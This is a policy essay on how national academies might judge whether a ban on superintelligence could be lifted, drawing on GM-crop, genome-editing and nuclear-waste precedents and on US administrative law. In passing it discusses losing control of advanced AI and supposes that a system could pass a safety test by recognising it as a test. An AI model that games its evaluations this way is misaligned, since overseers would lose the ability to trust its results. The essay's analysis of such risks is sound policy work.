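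Supporters of the technology wanted a stronger statement. The Genetic Literacy Project, which favours crop biotechnology, describes the dispute in *Debate heats up*. Val Giddings, a former vice president of the biotechnology industry's trade association, and Henry Miller, formerly of the Food and Drug Administration, complained of "far more equivocation than the data justify". They also objected to the weight the committee gave to public opinion, arguing that scientific facts are not decided by vote. The committee replied that it had accurately reported how strong or weak the evidence was, and that its conclusions about particular crops and traits would disappoint anyone who wanted blanket approval or condemnation. Opponents of the technology mostly attacked the committee members' undisclosed ties to industry.

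The 2016 report's health finding was testable, and nothing since has overturned it. But the report came out 20 years after farmers first planted genetically engineered crops on a large scale, when these crops already covered about nine-tenths of American maize and soybean fields. The National Academy of Sciences took a bigger risk in 1987, when its short paper found no evidence that moving genes between species created unique hazards. A committee on superintelligence would be in the position of the 1987 group, without two decades of use to examine. A government deciding whether to lift a ban would also want the blanket answer that the 2016 committee declined to give.

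### What the National Academies have said about AI

The Academies have recently published assessments of AI's effects on work, biology and cybersecurity. The committee on work, which finished its study in late 2024, expected AI to raise productivity but thought nobody could predict the full effect on jobs, and it recommended that the government collect better data. These conclusions are so cautious that later events can hardly prove them wrong. But the report's description of what models could do quickly went out of date, because the length of the tasks they can complete has been doubling every few months.

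The National Academies' report on biology, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025), made riskier judgments. The Department of Defense had asked how AI tools for biological design might change the danger of biological weapons, especially agents that could cause an epidemic. The committee assessed three possible misuses.

| Possible misuse | What AI tools could do, according to the committee |
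|---|---|
| Designing toxins | They could already do it, but the harm would probably stay local. |
| Making an existing germ more harmful | They might predict a few relevant features, but the data were too poor for more. |
| Designing a virus from scratch | No available tool could do it, and no suitable training data were known to exist. |

A National Academies committee judged that designing a virus that can reproduce by building it up with protein-design models was "far beyond the capabilities of existing tools". The committee excluded general chatbots from its study and noted that it had not made a formal risk assessment, which would also have to consider who might want to cause harm.

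Six months later, in September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design complete, working viruses. The study has since appeared in *Science*. According to InnovateBio's *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 could infect bacteria. The new viruses resemble a natural one, ΦX174, which infects only bacteria and is harmless to people.

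The committee's finding can still be defended. The researchers started from a known virus, and they used models trained on whole genomes instead of the protein-design models that the committee had called inadequate. Nobody has shown that the method works for viruses that infect people. Even so, an official who read in March that no tool could design a virus would have been badly surprised in September. The committee was not out of touch with the field. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), an appendix to the report, surveyed the available tools, and Brian Hie later co-wrote the virus study.

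The committee had at least prepared for its findings to go out of date. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government would watch for particular advances and reassess the danger when one occurred. One trigger for reassessment was an AI model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". A success rate of about one in 20 may or may not count as predictable, so the trigger should have included a numerical threshold. The response has also been slow. In July 2026 the National Institutes of Health introduced a policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful, but the policy doesn't cover purely computer-based design unless the work involves an "entity of concern". Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told The New York Times (2026) that there is no consensus on how to judge the danger of a virus designed by AI.

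*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), a rapid expert consultation published in June, is the Academies' newest assessment. The three experts expected AI to favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time and skill that an attack requires. In the longer run, it could favour defenders if organisations used it to find and repair weaknesses continuously. The experts thought restricting access to the most advanced models would help only temporarily. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), written for the Academies, reports their warning that AI's cyber abilities were developing faster than anyone could measure them.

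Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous category in its own safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, describes the announcement. The consultation was quick, and the announcement fits its near-term forecast, so events have not contradicted it. But the forecast is hard to test. The three experts said that attackers would gain for a while and defenders might gain later, but not how long the near term would last or how much damage to expect, so almost any outcome would fit.

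### Whether either academy is studying superintelligence

Neither the National Academies nor the Royal Society appears to have begun a study of superintelligence or of how people might lose control of AI. In late September, Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, listed the American academies' recent work: the three assessments above and a 2024 effort on using AI responsibly in research. In the same article, Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, said the Academies were continually looking for ways to explore how AI could be pursued safely. The closest items in a longer list of activities, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence*, are a 2022 opinion piece on keeping human control over AI and an article about the machine-learning study that set aside the wider debate on AI safety.

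The pressure on the Royal Society has come from its own members. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or foreign members wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, expressing "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". They asked the Society to declare an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* stated that none of its signatories had any significant involvement with AI companies. The mathematician Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry.

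Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained why mathematicians in particular had written. People often dismiss warnings about AI as hype from the companies that sell it, but mathematicians can see for themselves how fast the models are improving at mathematics. This makes them good witnesses to the pace of progress, though it gives them no special knowledge of whether anyone can control the result.

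The Society responded with a conference on mathematics and AI on 29 October, which Ben Green helped to organise. About 300 people attended and another 700 joined online. In *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Luckhurst (2026) doubted that this was what the signatories had in mind. On his blog, in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo quotes the Society's description of its summary of the meeting. The description lists discovery, the checking of proofs, human understanding, publishing, recognition and careers, but does not mention the danger to humanity that prompted the letter.

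An international panel led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa has already reported that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, according to the news network Rudaw. National academies have not yet started on the subject, so a government that wanted a verdict from one soon might not get it.

### What carries over to superintelligence

In all four historical cases, people could test the assessment against the world and change course if it was wrong.

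| Technology | What tested the assessment | How far people could correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | experiments with weakened bacteria | regulators loosened the rules in stages and could have tightened them again |
| CFCs | measurements of the atmosphere | governments phased out CFCs, but Antarctic ozone may not recover until the 2060s |
| Carbon nanotubes | tests on mice | employers and regulators can limit exposure |
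| Engineered crops | 20 years of farming and eating | farmers can stop planting a variety, though its genes may spread |

The AI companies' best reply is that their technology also develops in stages. Each model is somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can learn from one before building the next, much as biologists did when they relaxed their precautions. This works as long as people can survive each failure, but the worst failures may appear only in systems so capable that people would not survive them. Similarly, the ozone models gave sensible results for most of the atmosphere but failed over Antarctica, where conditions allowed a reaction that nobody had included.

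A committee can make some allowance for what it may have missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that it puts the chance of catastrophe from known dangers at 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has overlooked something important, in which case the risk would be 20%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. Reporting only the 0.1% would repeat the mistake of the ozone reports. Nearly all of the overall risk comes from the possibility of an oversight, so further study of the known dangers would barely reduce it.

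A committee's verdict on superintelligence would also be hard to check against what happened. If it put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and none followed, that would be little evidence that the true risk wasn't 10%, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 99% in the first case and 90% in the second. If a catastrophe did follow, there might be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

An academy could still build a track record before anyone relied on its judgment. A standing committee could publish dated forecasts of how the next generation of models will behave, such as how often they will break rules during tests. Each forecast would give a range that the committee is 90% sure will contain the actual result, so about 18 out of 20 ranges should do so. If only 12 did, a government would know that the committee was overconfident about systems it could examine, and should trust it even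 less about a system that nobody has built.

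## The 2020 genome-editing commission as a precedent for a go or no-go ruling

Heritable genome editing is the closest academies have come to ruling on whether a dangerous technology may go ahead. A genome editor is a molecular tool that changes DNA at a chosen place. The best known, CRISPR, cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to mend the break. Doctors have edited the blood cells of patients with sickle cell disease, but those patients don't pass the changes on to their children. Heritable editing changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo that doctors then use to start a pregnancy, so the child can pass the change on to later generations. It could let parents who carry a serious genetic disease have healthy children who are genetically their own. Most such parents can already do this by having doctors create several embryos in a laboratory and implant one without the disease.

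### The conditions of 2015 beside those for superintelligence

In December 2015, American, British and Chinese academies hosted a summit on gene editing in Washington. Its 12 organisers included Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call for a pause on recombinant DNA. Their closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), said that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until two conditions were met, and that no proposed use yet met them. The conditions resemble the two in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but the wording differs in important ways.

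| | Gene-editing summit, 2015 | *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved" | it "will be done safely and controllably" |
| How to judge safety | by balancing risks, potential benefits and alternatives | not stated |
| Who must agree about safety | not stated | scientists, broadly |
| The public | "broad societal consensus" that the proposed application is appropriate | strong support for superintelligence |
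| Oversight | regulators must supervise any use | not stated |
| Force | researchers and doctors should hold back, and nations should harmonise their rules | governments should prohibit development |
| Review | on a regular basis | not stated |

Neither text specifies who would judge whether its conditions are met. The 2015 organisers asked the academies to lead a permanent international forum to inform governments and recommend guidelines, but did not give it the power to make that judgement.

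The 2015 safety condition explicitly includes a judgment about acceptable risk, since somebody has to balance risks against benefits. The public condition was easier to meet one use at a time. A country could accept editing to prevent a fatal childhood disease and reject it for making children taller. A superintelligence could do almost anything, so the public would have to accept or refuse all its uses together.

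The 2015 statement was weak evidence of consensus because it recorded the views of the summit's 12 organisers. *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns on the social effects of genetic technology, points out that the summit was not designed to produce agreement among its participants.

### How the demand for public consensus faded

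The condition of broad societal consensus lasted about 14 months. In February 2017 a committee of the US academies published *Human Genome Editing: Science, Ethics, and Governance*, which concluded that regulators could permit clinical trials of heritable editing that met a list of criteria. These included a serious disease, no reasonable alternatives, credible evidence from earlier research, strict oversight and plans to follow the children and their descendants. The public would take part in a continuing reassessment of benefits and risks, but the committee did not require broad consensus before trials could begin.

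| Year | Who wrote it | What society had to do before clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | summit organisers | reach broad consensus that the use was appropriate |
| 2017 | committee of the US academies | take part in continuing reassessment |
| 2018 | organisers of a second summit | no prior agreement, though researchers had to attend to effects on society |
| 2020 | international commission | engage widely and approve, country by country |
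| 2023 | organisers of a third summit | make it legal |

Consensus was probably impossible to measure, and on a strict reading it would have given any large religious or political minority a permanent veto. But because nobody was responsible for enforcing the condition, experts who found it unworkable were able to replace it in a report, without a vote by any legislature. The public condition for superintelligence is just as vague, and a later committee could reinterpret it in the same way unless a law defined it.

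In November 2018, just before the second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called his claim deeply disturbing and faulted the work for an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed study, failures to protect the people involved and a lack of transparency. In December 2019 Chinese state media reported that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, according to Research Professional News' *International panel says technology first needs to prove its safety*.

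Two Chinese scientists had signed the 2015 statement, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted the summit, but He went ahead anyway. The 2018 organisers condemned him and still thought the risks too great for any clinical trial to start. But they also wrote that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" toward such trials, meaning the steps from laboratory research to use in patients.

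### The commission and its charge

The US National Academy of Medicine, the NAS and the Royal Society convened a commission to define that pathway. It had 18 members from 10 countries, according to Research Money's *Human genome editing is not safe for clinical use*. Richard Lifton, president of Rockefeller University, and Kay Davies, a geneticist at Oxford, chaired it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was not a convener this time.

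The births had revealed that there was no broad international consensus on which uses of editing society would accept, or even on what evidence would show that it could be done safely, according to the foreword to the commission's report, the National Academies and Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). The commission's task was to address the second problem by setting out the scientific requirements. It did not judge whether a safe method should ever be used. Each country would decide that for itself, after a public debate informed by ethical and religious views, patients' needs, and questions of cost and access.

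This division let the academies take on a subject they might otherwise have had to refuse. Nobody could yet show that heritable editing was safe, but experts could say what evidence would be needed. An academy could do the same for superintelligence before there is a system to judge.

The boundary between technical questions and governance was hard to keep. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Genome-Edited Babies* notes that the last chapter and four of the 11 recommendations cover national and international governance, although a separate World Health Organization (WHO) committee was already working on that. The commission could reply that a technical standard is of little use if nobody applies it.

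### The standard for a first use

The commission reported in September 2020, about 22 months after He's announcement. It recommended that nobody try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes efficiently and reliably, without undesired ones. It found that these criteria "have not yet been met". Before a first use, laboratory studies of a significant number of human embryos would have to show that the process could produce enough embryos that:

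- have the intended edit and no other change at that place in the DNA;
- have no significant excess of new variants elsewhere, compared with similar unedited embryos;
- show no sign that editing caused mosaicism, in which cells of one embryo have different DNA;
- are of good enough quality to start a pregnancy; and
- have the wrong number of chromosomes no more often than embryos from ordinary fertility treatment.

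A laboratory can count most of these, and ordinary fertility treatment supplies a baseline for some of them. But the commission did not say how many embryos make a significant number or how much efficiency is enough, so whoever applies the standard has to decide. A small study can also meet the requirement of "no significant excess" by failing to detect a real one. Suppose unedited embryos have about 70 new variants each, varying by chance with a standard deviation of about eight, and editing adds five more. A study of 10 edited and 10 unedited embryos would miss the difference nearly three times out of four at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would need about 45 of each to have an 80% chance of finding it.

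Doctors would also have to remove a few cells from each embryo and check them before implanting it. This check cannot replace evidence that the method is reliable, because checking every cell would destroy the embryo and a small sample can miss unwanted changes. If one cell in ten had such a change, and the affected cells were scattered at random, a sample of five cells would contain none of them 59% of the time.

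The commission then limited who could use genome editing first. The disease had to be serious and caused by a single gene, and the edit had to turn the harmful variant into a common, harmless one. Doctors could not implant an edited embryo that had not needed the edit. The parents had to have no other way of having a healthy child genetically related to them both, or extremely poor prospects of having one. The commission defined extremely poor prospects as meaning that 25% or fewer of the couple's embryos were expected to be unaffected and that at least one attempt at testing and selecting embryos had failed.

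These limits exclude nearly everyone. When both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, three-quarters of their embryos should be unaffected, so they can select one of those. When both parents have the disease, every embryo will inherit it, and editing may be their only option. Couples in which each parent has one copy of the variant for the same dominant disease also meet the 25% limit, but they can qualify only if doctors learn to tell which embryos need editing, or to exclude those edited needlessly.

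News reports of the result differed in emphasis. Research Money's headline was that editing was not safe for clinical use, while Research Professional News reported that the panel had "cautiously opened the door". Both were fair, because the commission ruled against clinical use for now but set conditions for allowing it later. According to a commentary from the International Science Council, the commission had not advocated a moratorium, but no scientist in the field could now claim to be ignorant of the norms.

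### The panel that was supposed to say when

The commission recommended that countries set up a separate body, an International Scientific Advisory Panel, before any clinical use. The panel's independent experts, drawn from many disciplines, would follow scientific developments, assess whether the commission's requirements had been met for a particular use, and review what happened to any children born. A second international body, which would also include members from outside science, would consider each new class of use beyond the first. National regulators would still rule on every application.

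The panel was the closest thing in the commission's plan to a judge of safety. But it did not exist yet, and the International Science Council commentary noted that the commission's proposals for regulation had to wait for WHO's report.

WHO's committee also had 18 members, and Lowry (2021), in *WHO Panel Recommends Global Standards for Oversight and Governance*, reported for the US academies that the commission's work had informed it. But the committee's remit excluded safety and efficacy because the academies' commission was covering them. In WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), the committee wrote that no single international body could have sole responsibility for governing the technology. It considered several models for a permanent body, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and noted that all would cost considerably more than existing international efforts. Its nine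 recommendations covered registries of trials, confidential reporting of abuses, and cooperation among regulators, but none would have created the scientific panel.

The two committees were also not fully independent of each other. Five of WHO's 18 members had signed the 2015 or 2018 summit statement, and one of its chairs, Margaret Hamburg, was a former foreign secretary of the US National Academy of Medicine. A small field has few experts to fill its committees, so agreement between an academy and an international body on superintelligence might likewise reflect the views of the same people.

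The third summit met in London in March 2023. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". The organisers required at least reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight, and found that none of this was in place. They did not mention the panel, and nobody appears to have created it since. The academies had kept holding summits and WHO had opened a registry, but a standing panel would have needed money, members and some agreement about whose verdict it was giving.

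### The pressure since 2025

In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) said their reasons were a lack of evidence for safety, the small number of cases in which editing would be needed, and the absence of a global ethical consensus. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes the three as representing biotechnology organisations as well as scientists and patients. Some of their members develop treatments for people already born, so they also have a commercial reason to fear a scandal over edited babies.

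The three groups repeated the call in November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), because companies were trying to make heritable editing seem normal. A moratorium with an end date needs no judge until then, which is one reason Finke preferred fixed periods for limits on AI. But the end date doesn't depend on the evidence, so the moratorium would still hold in 2030 if editing had become safe, and would lapse in 2035 even if it had not.

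The best recent evidence comes from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, which tried base editing on human embryos. A base editor changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. *Nature* published the results on 9 September 2026, and AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) describes them. In some experiments every cell of the embryo had the intended edit, and development looked normal. But the editor also made unintended changes near the target and elsewhere, left some embryos mosaic, and sometimes deleted large pieces of chromosomes, though much less often than CRISPR. According to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*, high levels of some editors' genetic instructions stopped development altogether, but the team may be able to avoid this by injecting the editor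 as a finished protein.

The method fails the 2020 list's requirements on accuracy at the target, new variants elsewhere in the genome, and mosaicism. Egli agreed that embryos cannot currently be edited safely for patients. A reader could reach that conclusion without the missing panel, because the commission had published its requirements before the results came in.

The panel would have been more useful in June, when Egli's team posted an early version of the work. The research digest *Article Watch, August 2026* (2026) gives its title as "Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations". Three months later the team reported large deletions. A verdict based on the title alone would have needed correcting by autumn, so a committee on superintelligence should be slow to rely on a developer's first announcement that a method works.

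Companies are now involved in this research. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that Nucleus Genomics, whose chief clinical officer co-authored the study, will support its next stage because the US government does not fund research on human embryos. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that another startup, Origin Genomics of New York, aims to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. No international panel will be in place to check the company's claim if it announces success.

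### How far the precedent reaches

The genome-editing case supports the idea of an academy ruling. Experts from 10 countries agreed on written requirements for a technology that nobody had shown to be safe, stated that the requirements were not met, and kept the scientific question separate from each country's decision. Later summits relaxed the demand for public consensus but did not soften the technical finding. The nearest equivalent for superintelligence would be a published list of results that an alignment method had to achieve, agreed before any developer applied.

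Writing that list for superintelligence would be much harder. A laboratory can sequence an embryo's DNA and compare it with the intended sequence, but there is no such reference for a safe superintelligence. Unlike an embryo, a system could also pass a test because it recognised the test. Even with genome editing, safety could be fully determined only through human use, as the commission acknowledged. The bioengineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American, in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, that "real safety" involves the birth of the child and long-term follow-up.

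That last step is terrible for a child it harms, but regulators could stop after the first bad result. The edited children would not have children for perhaps 20 years, so there would be time to advise them before a harmful change spread. The commission could also begin with a handful of couples who had no alternative. A government could license a superintelligence only for cancer research, but the system would have the same abilities as one licensed for everything, and people might not get the chance to stop after its first serious failure.

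The commission also faced little organised pressure to approve. Many countries already prohibited clinical use, and none had decided to allow it. Since late 2015, Congress had barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. A favourable finding would not have lifted any of these restrictions, and few investors were waiting for one. By contrast, some of the world's most valuable companies would be waiting for a verdict that could end a ban on superintelligence.

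The largest gap in the precedent is that the commission never had to say yes. When a technology is plainly not ready, a careful committee and one that would always refuse will both say "not yet", so those rulings can't be used to tell them apart. Refusing is also safer for the institution, because the families who might have benefited are hard to identify, while harm to a child would be widely reported. Developers could reasonably ask an academy what evidence would persuade it to approve, and should get the answer in writing.

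The commission left approval to a panel it had no power to create. A legislature that makes the end of a ban depend on a scientific finding should therefore use the same law to set up the body that will make the finding, give it a budget, and set a rule for choosing its members. If the legislature waits until a developer applies, the developer will have a strong interest in who gets appointed.

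## Laws that tie government decisions to academy findings

An academy's report has only the legal force that a legislature gives it. A ban on superintelligence could give a safety verdict any of three degrees of force:

1. A government agency must consider the report before deciding whether to lift the ban, but may disagree with it.
2. The agency's decision must be consistent with the report.
3. The ban ends automatically when the academy finds that the condition has been met.

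Congress has required the government to consider academy reports when deciding veterans' benefits, and to make a nuclear waste standard consistent with academy findings. A law that gave academy findings automatic legal effect would go further than either requirement and might be unconstitutional.

### The radiation standard for Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site the Department of Energy could study for permanent underground storage of nuclear waste. Some of the waste would stay radioactive for millions of years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set a limit on how much radiation could reach people living nearby and decide how long the limit would apply.

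Section 801 of a 1992 law, set out in EPA's *Energy Policy Act of 1992*, required the agency's standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the National Academy of Sciences' findings and recommendations. The academy had until the end of 1993 to report, and EPA then had a year to issue the standards. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text explained that they wanted expert guidance from the academy, not a finished standard, and that EPA would keep its discretion over public health. Their explanation gave EPA more freedom than the law's wording seemed to.

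The academy's committee reported in 1995 that the greatest risk to people might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after the store closed, and that the local geology was stable enough for scientists to assess most of the store's physical performance over about a million years. It recommended that the limit apply at the time of greatest risk. EPA's general rules for nuclear waste stopped at 10,000 years, and the committee found no scientific basis for that cutoff or any other. But it added that the choice of period also had policy aspects, which it had not addressed.

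EPA adopted a 10,000-year compliance period anyway. During that period, its 2001 rule allowed a person living about 18 kilometres south of the store to receive at most 15 millirems a year from it, roughly a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources. The Department of Energy also had to calculate the peak dose after 10,000 years, but the store could comply with the rule however high that dose was.

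The agency acknowledged that the academy had recommended something else. It argued that longer forecasts were too uncertain to base regulation on, that it used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste, and that many foreign programmes did the same. Nevada and several environmental groups sued.

### Why the court struck the limit down

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* in July 2004. The judges used a two-step test called *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. They first asked whether the statute was clear. If it was ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency.

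The judges found the phrase "consistent with" ambiguous. Earlier cases had held that it requires compatibility rather than an exact match, so EPA did not have to follow the academy on every point. But they thought no reasonable reading allowed EPA to reject the academy's recommendation and adopt the period that the academy had rejected. They wrote that the result might have been different if EPA had started from the time of greatest risk and then adjusted the standard for policy concerns that the academy had not considered.

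EPA's best argument was that the academy had said the choice involved policy. The D.C. Circuit replied that one general remark could not override a specific recommendation that the committee had repeated throughout its report. The court said EPA could either write a standard consistent with the report or ask Congress for permission to depart from it.

The judges were probably right about the statute, but their ruling made the committee's answer to an ethical question binding along with its geology, because section 801 covered the academy's recommendations as well as its findings. Even if science supplies no basis for any cut-off, whether the limit must last until the time of greatest risk also depends on how much protection the present generation owes to people living 300,000 years from now. A ban on superintelligence should require consistency only with the academy's findings on factual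 questions that the law lists.

### The million-year rule and the store that never opened

In 2008, 16 years after Congress passed the law, EPA issued a new standard that complied with it. The standard kept the limit of 15 millirems for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirems from then until a million years after the store closes. The academy's advice determined how long the protection would last, but EPA set the limits itself. It allowed nearly seven times as much radiation in the later period, which it had originally wanted to leave unregulated.

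The Department of Energy applied for a construction licence in June 2008, but the Obama administration opposed the project and tried to withdraw the application in 2010. Congress provided no new money after that year. *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal*, a 2016 history by the Congressional Research Service, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended its review in 2011 and that a court ordered it in 2013 to continue with the roughly $11 million it had left. In January 2015 the commission's staff concluded that the application met the safety requirements, although the department still lacked the necessary land and water rights. The licensing hearing remained suspended, and the store has never opened.

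Section 801 could stop EPA from adopting a standard that the academy had rejected, but it could not make later governments support the nuclear waste store. A similar clause in a ban on superintelligence would prevent an agency from lifting the ban against the academy's advice. The agency could still keep the ban after a favourable verdict, and Congress could still repeal it after an unfavourable one.

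### A weaker duty in the Agent Orange Act

American forces sprayed herbicides over Vietnam during the war, including Agent Orange, which contained the toxic pollutant dioxin. Veterans who later fell ill could rarely prove that the spraying was responsible. In the *Agent Orange Act of 1991*, Congress let the Department of Veterans Affairs presume the connection for certain diseases, so veterans who had served in Vietnam and developed one of them did not have to prove its cause.

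The act listed three kinds of disease and left decisions about others to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, with advice from the National Academy of Sciences. For each disease, the academy would assess whether it was statistically linked to herbicides, how much the risk had risen, and whether there was a plausible biological mechanism. The Secretary had to "take into account" the academy's reports and all other sound evidence, and decide within 60 days of receiving a report. If the Secretary decided not to add a disease, he had to publish a scientific explanation. When he signed the act, Bush (1991) praised the work of the government's existing advisory committee but acknowledged that some people wanted a review from outside the government.

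Congress set the standard of proof itself. A disease qualified if the credible evidence for a link was at least as strong as the evidence against it, so a tie favoured the veteran. Congress evidently preferred to compensate some veterans whose illness had another cause rather than turn away others whom the herbicides had harmed. A ban on superintelligence should instead stay in place if the evidence on safety is evenly balanced, because a mistaken approval could be irreversible.

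The department often acted on weak evidence. It added prostate cancer in 1996, type 2 diabetes in 2001, and ischaemic heart disease and Parkinson's disease in 2010, although the academy's reviewers had classed the evidence for each as "limited or suggestive". It declined to add high blood pressure when the evidence had the same grade. In 2018 the reviewers raised that grade to "sufficient", but the department did not add the disease. Congress added it in 2022. By then the department's duty to answer each report within 60 days had lapsed.

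*Improving the Presumptive Disability Decision-Making Process for Veterans* (2008), a report by the academies' own medical arm, the Institute of Medicine, described the standards for such decisions as "somewhat opaque". But the act did require the department to respond publicly to each report within 60 days, a deadline it sometimes missed. It also helped that most politicians wanted to be generous to veterans. With superintelligence, a generous decision would benefit AI companies, which are well organised, and a Secretary could publish reasons for overruling a cautious academy as easily as reasons for agreeing with it.

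### Giving government power to a private body

A law that gives automatic legal effect to the findings of the National Academy of Sciences raises a constitutional problem, because the academy is a private organisation. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners agree on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Court objected especially that the law gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated.

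Congress rewrote the law so that boards of coal producers could only propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in 1940. The resulting rule, known as the private nondelegation doctrine, allows private bodies to advise the government but not to exercise its power unsupervised.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private nonprofit corporation estimates the fund's costs and revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set what telephone companies must pay. Opponents complained that the commission approved whatever figures it received. The Court held that this did not matter, because a private body's recommendation could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely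 given".

A ban that ended as soon as the academy said so would have no such step. Its defenders could argue that *Carter Coal* concerned businesses regulating their competitors, whereas an academy does not sell AI. They could also cite *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), in which the Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory tobacco inspection at a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved. On this view, Congress can make a rule depend on a private decision if Congress wrote the rule. But in *Currin* a federal official had to select each tobacco market, and the academy's judgment about superintelligence would involve far more discretion than counting votes.

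The law on giving government power to private bodies is also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a dispute over a private authority that polices horse racing. One federal appeals court found the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional because it can investigate, fine and sue people without a federal agency's prior approval. Another found the agency's power to review penalties afterwards sufficient, at least to save the law from being struck down as a whole. Requests for the Supreme Court to settle the matter were pending in September 2026. A law that automatically tied a government decision to an academy's finding would fare badly under the stricter view, and review afterwards would be little use if a company had already built an uncontrollable system.

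Calling the academy a government body would not solve the problem. Courts have treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government because Congress created it for public purposes and the government controls its board. Congress also chartered the NAS, but the academy's members choose its leaders, so a court would probably consider it private. If a court did consider it part of the government, it might then ask whether the committee members had enough power to count as federal officers. The Constitution requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint such officers, and the president of the NAS is none of these.

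### What changed when *Chevron* ended

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the deference that the judges had given EPA. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means. EPA lost in 2004 even with that deference, so it would very probably lose the same case today.

The change matters more when the law can reasonably be read in more than one way. Suppose a law required any decision to lift a ban to be consistent with an academy's findings, and a committee reported that an alignment method was "promising but not yet demonstrated". The agency might argue that a limited licence was consistent with this finding. Before 2024, judges who found the law ambiguous had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency. Now they would decide for themselves which interpretation was best, which makes it harder for an administration to weaken the duty by reinterpreting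 it.

Judges would also make the final decision on what terms such as "controllably" mean. They may know no better than the agency what the word should mean for a superintelligence, so the legislature has another reason to define it. Courts still generally respect an agency's judgment on technical facts, and they must respect discretion that Congress has clearly and lawfully granted. A law that let the Secretary lift the ban whenever "appropriate" in light of the academy's report would therefore leave the Secretary much of the freedom that the end of *Chevron* might seem to have removed.

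### Three clauses for a ban on superintelligence

Suppose a ban sets a legal limit on the probability of specified catastrophes and has a cabinet secretary administer it. The three degrees of force could then read as follows.

| Degree of force | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Duty to consider | Before lifting the prohibition, the Secretary shall obtain and take into account a report by the Academy on whether the risk is below the legal limit, and shall publish reasons for any departure from it. |
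| Duty of consistency | The Secretary may lift the prohibition only if the Academy has found that the evidence shows the risk to be below the legal limit, but need not do so. |
| Automatic effect | The prohibition shall end 90 days after the Academy publishes a finding that the evidence shows the risk to be below the legal limit. |

The duty to consider is the safest legally, because the academy only advises. The duty of consistency should also survive a court challenge, since the Secretary makes the decision and the D.C. Circuit enforced a comparable duty in 2004. A developer could object that this duty lets a private body keep a criminal prohibition in force by withholding its approval. The government would reply that Congress imposed the prohibition and could remove it at any time.

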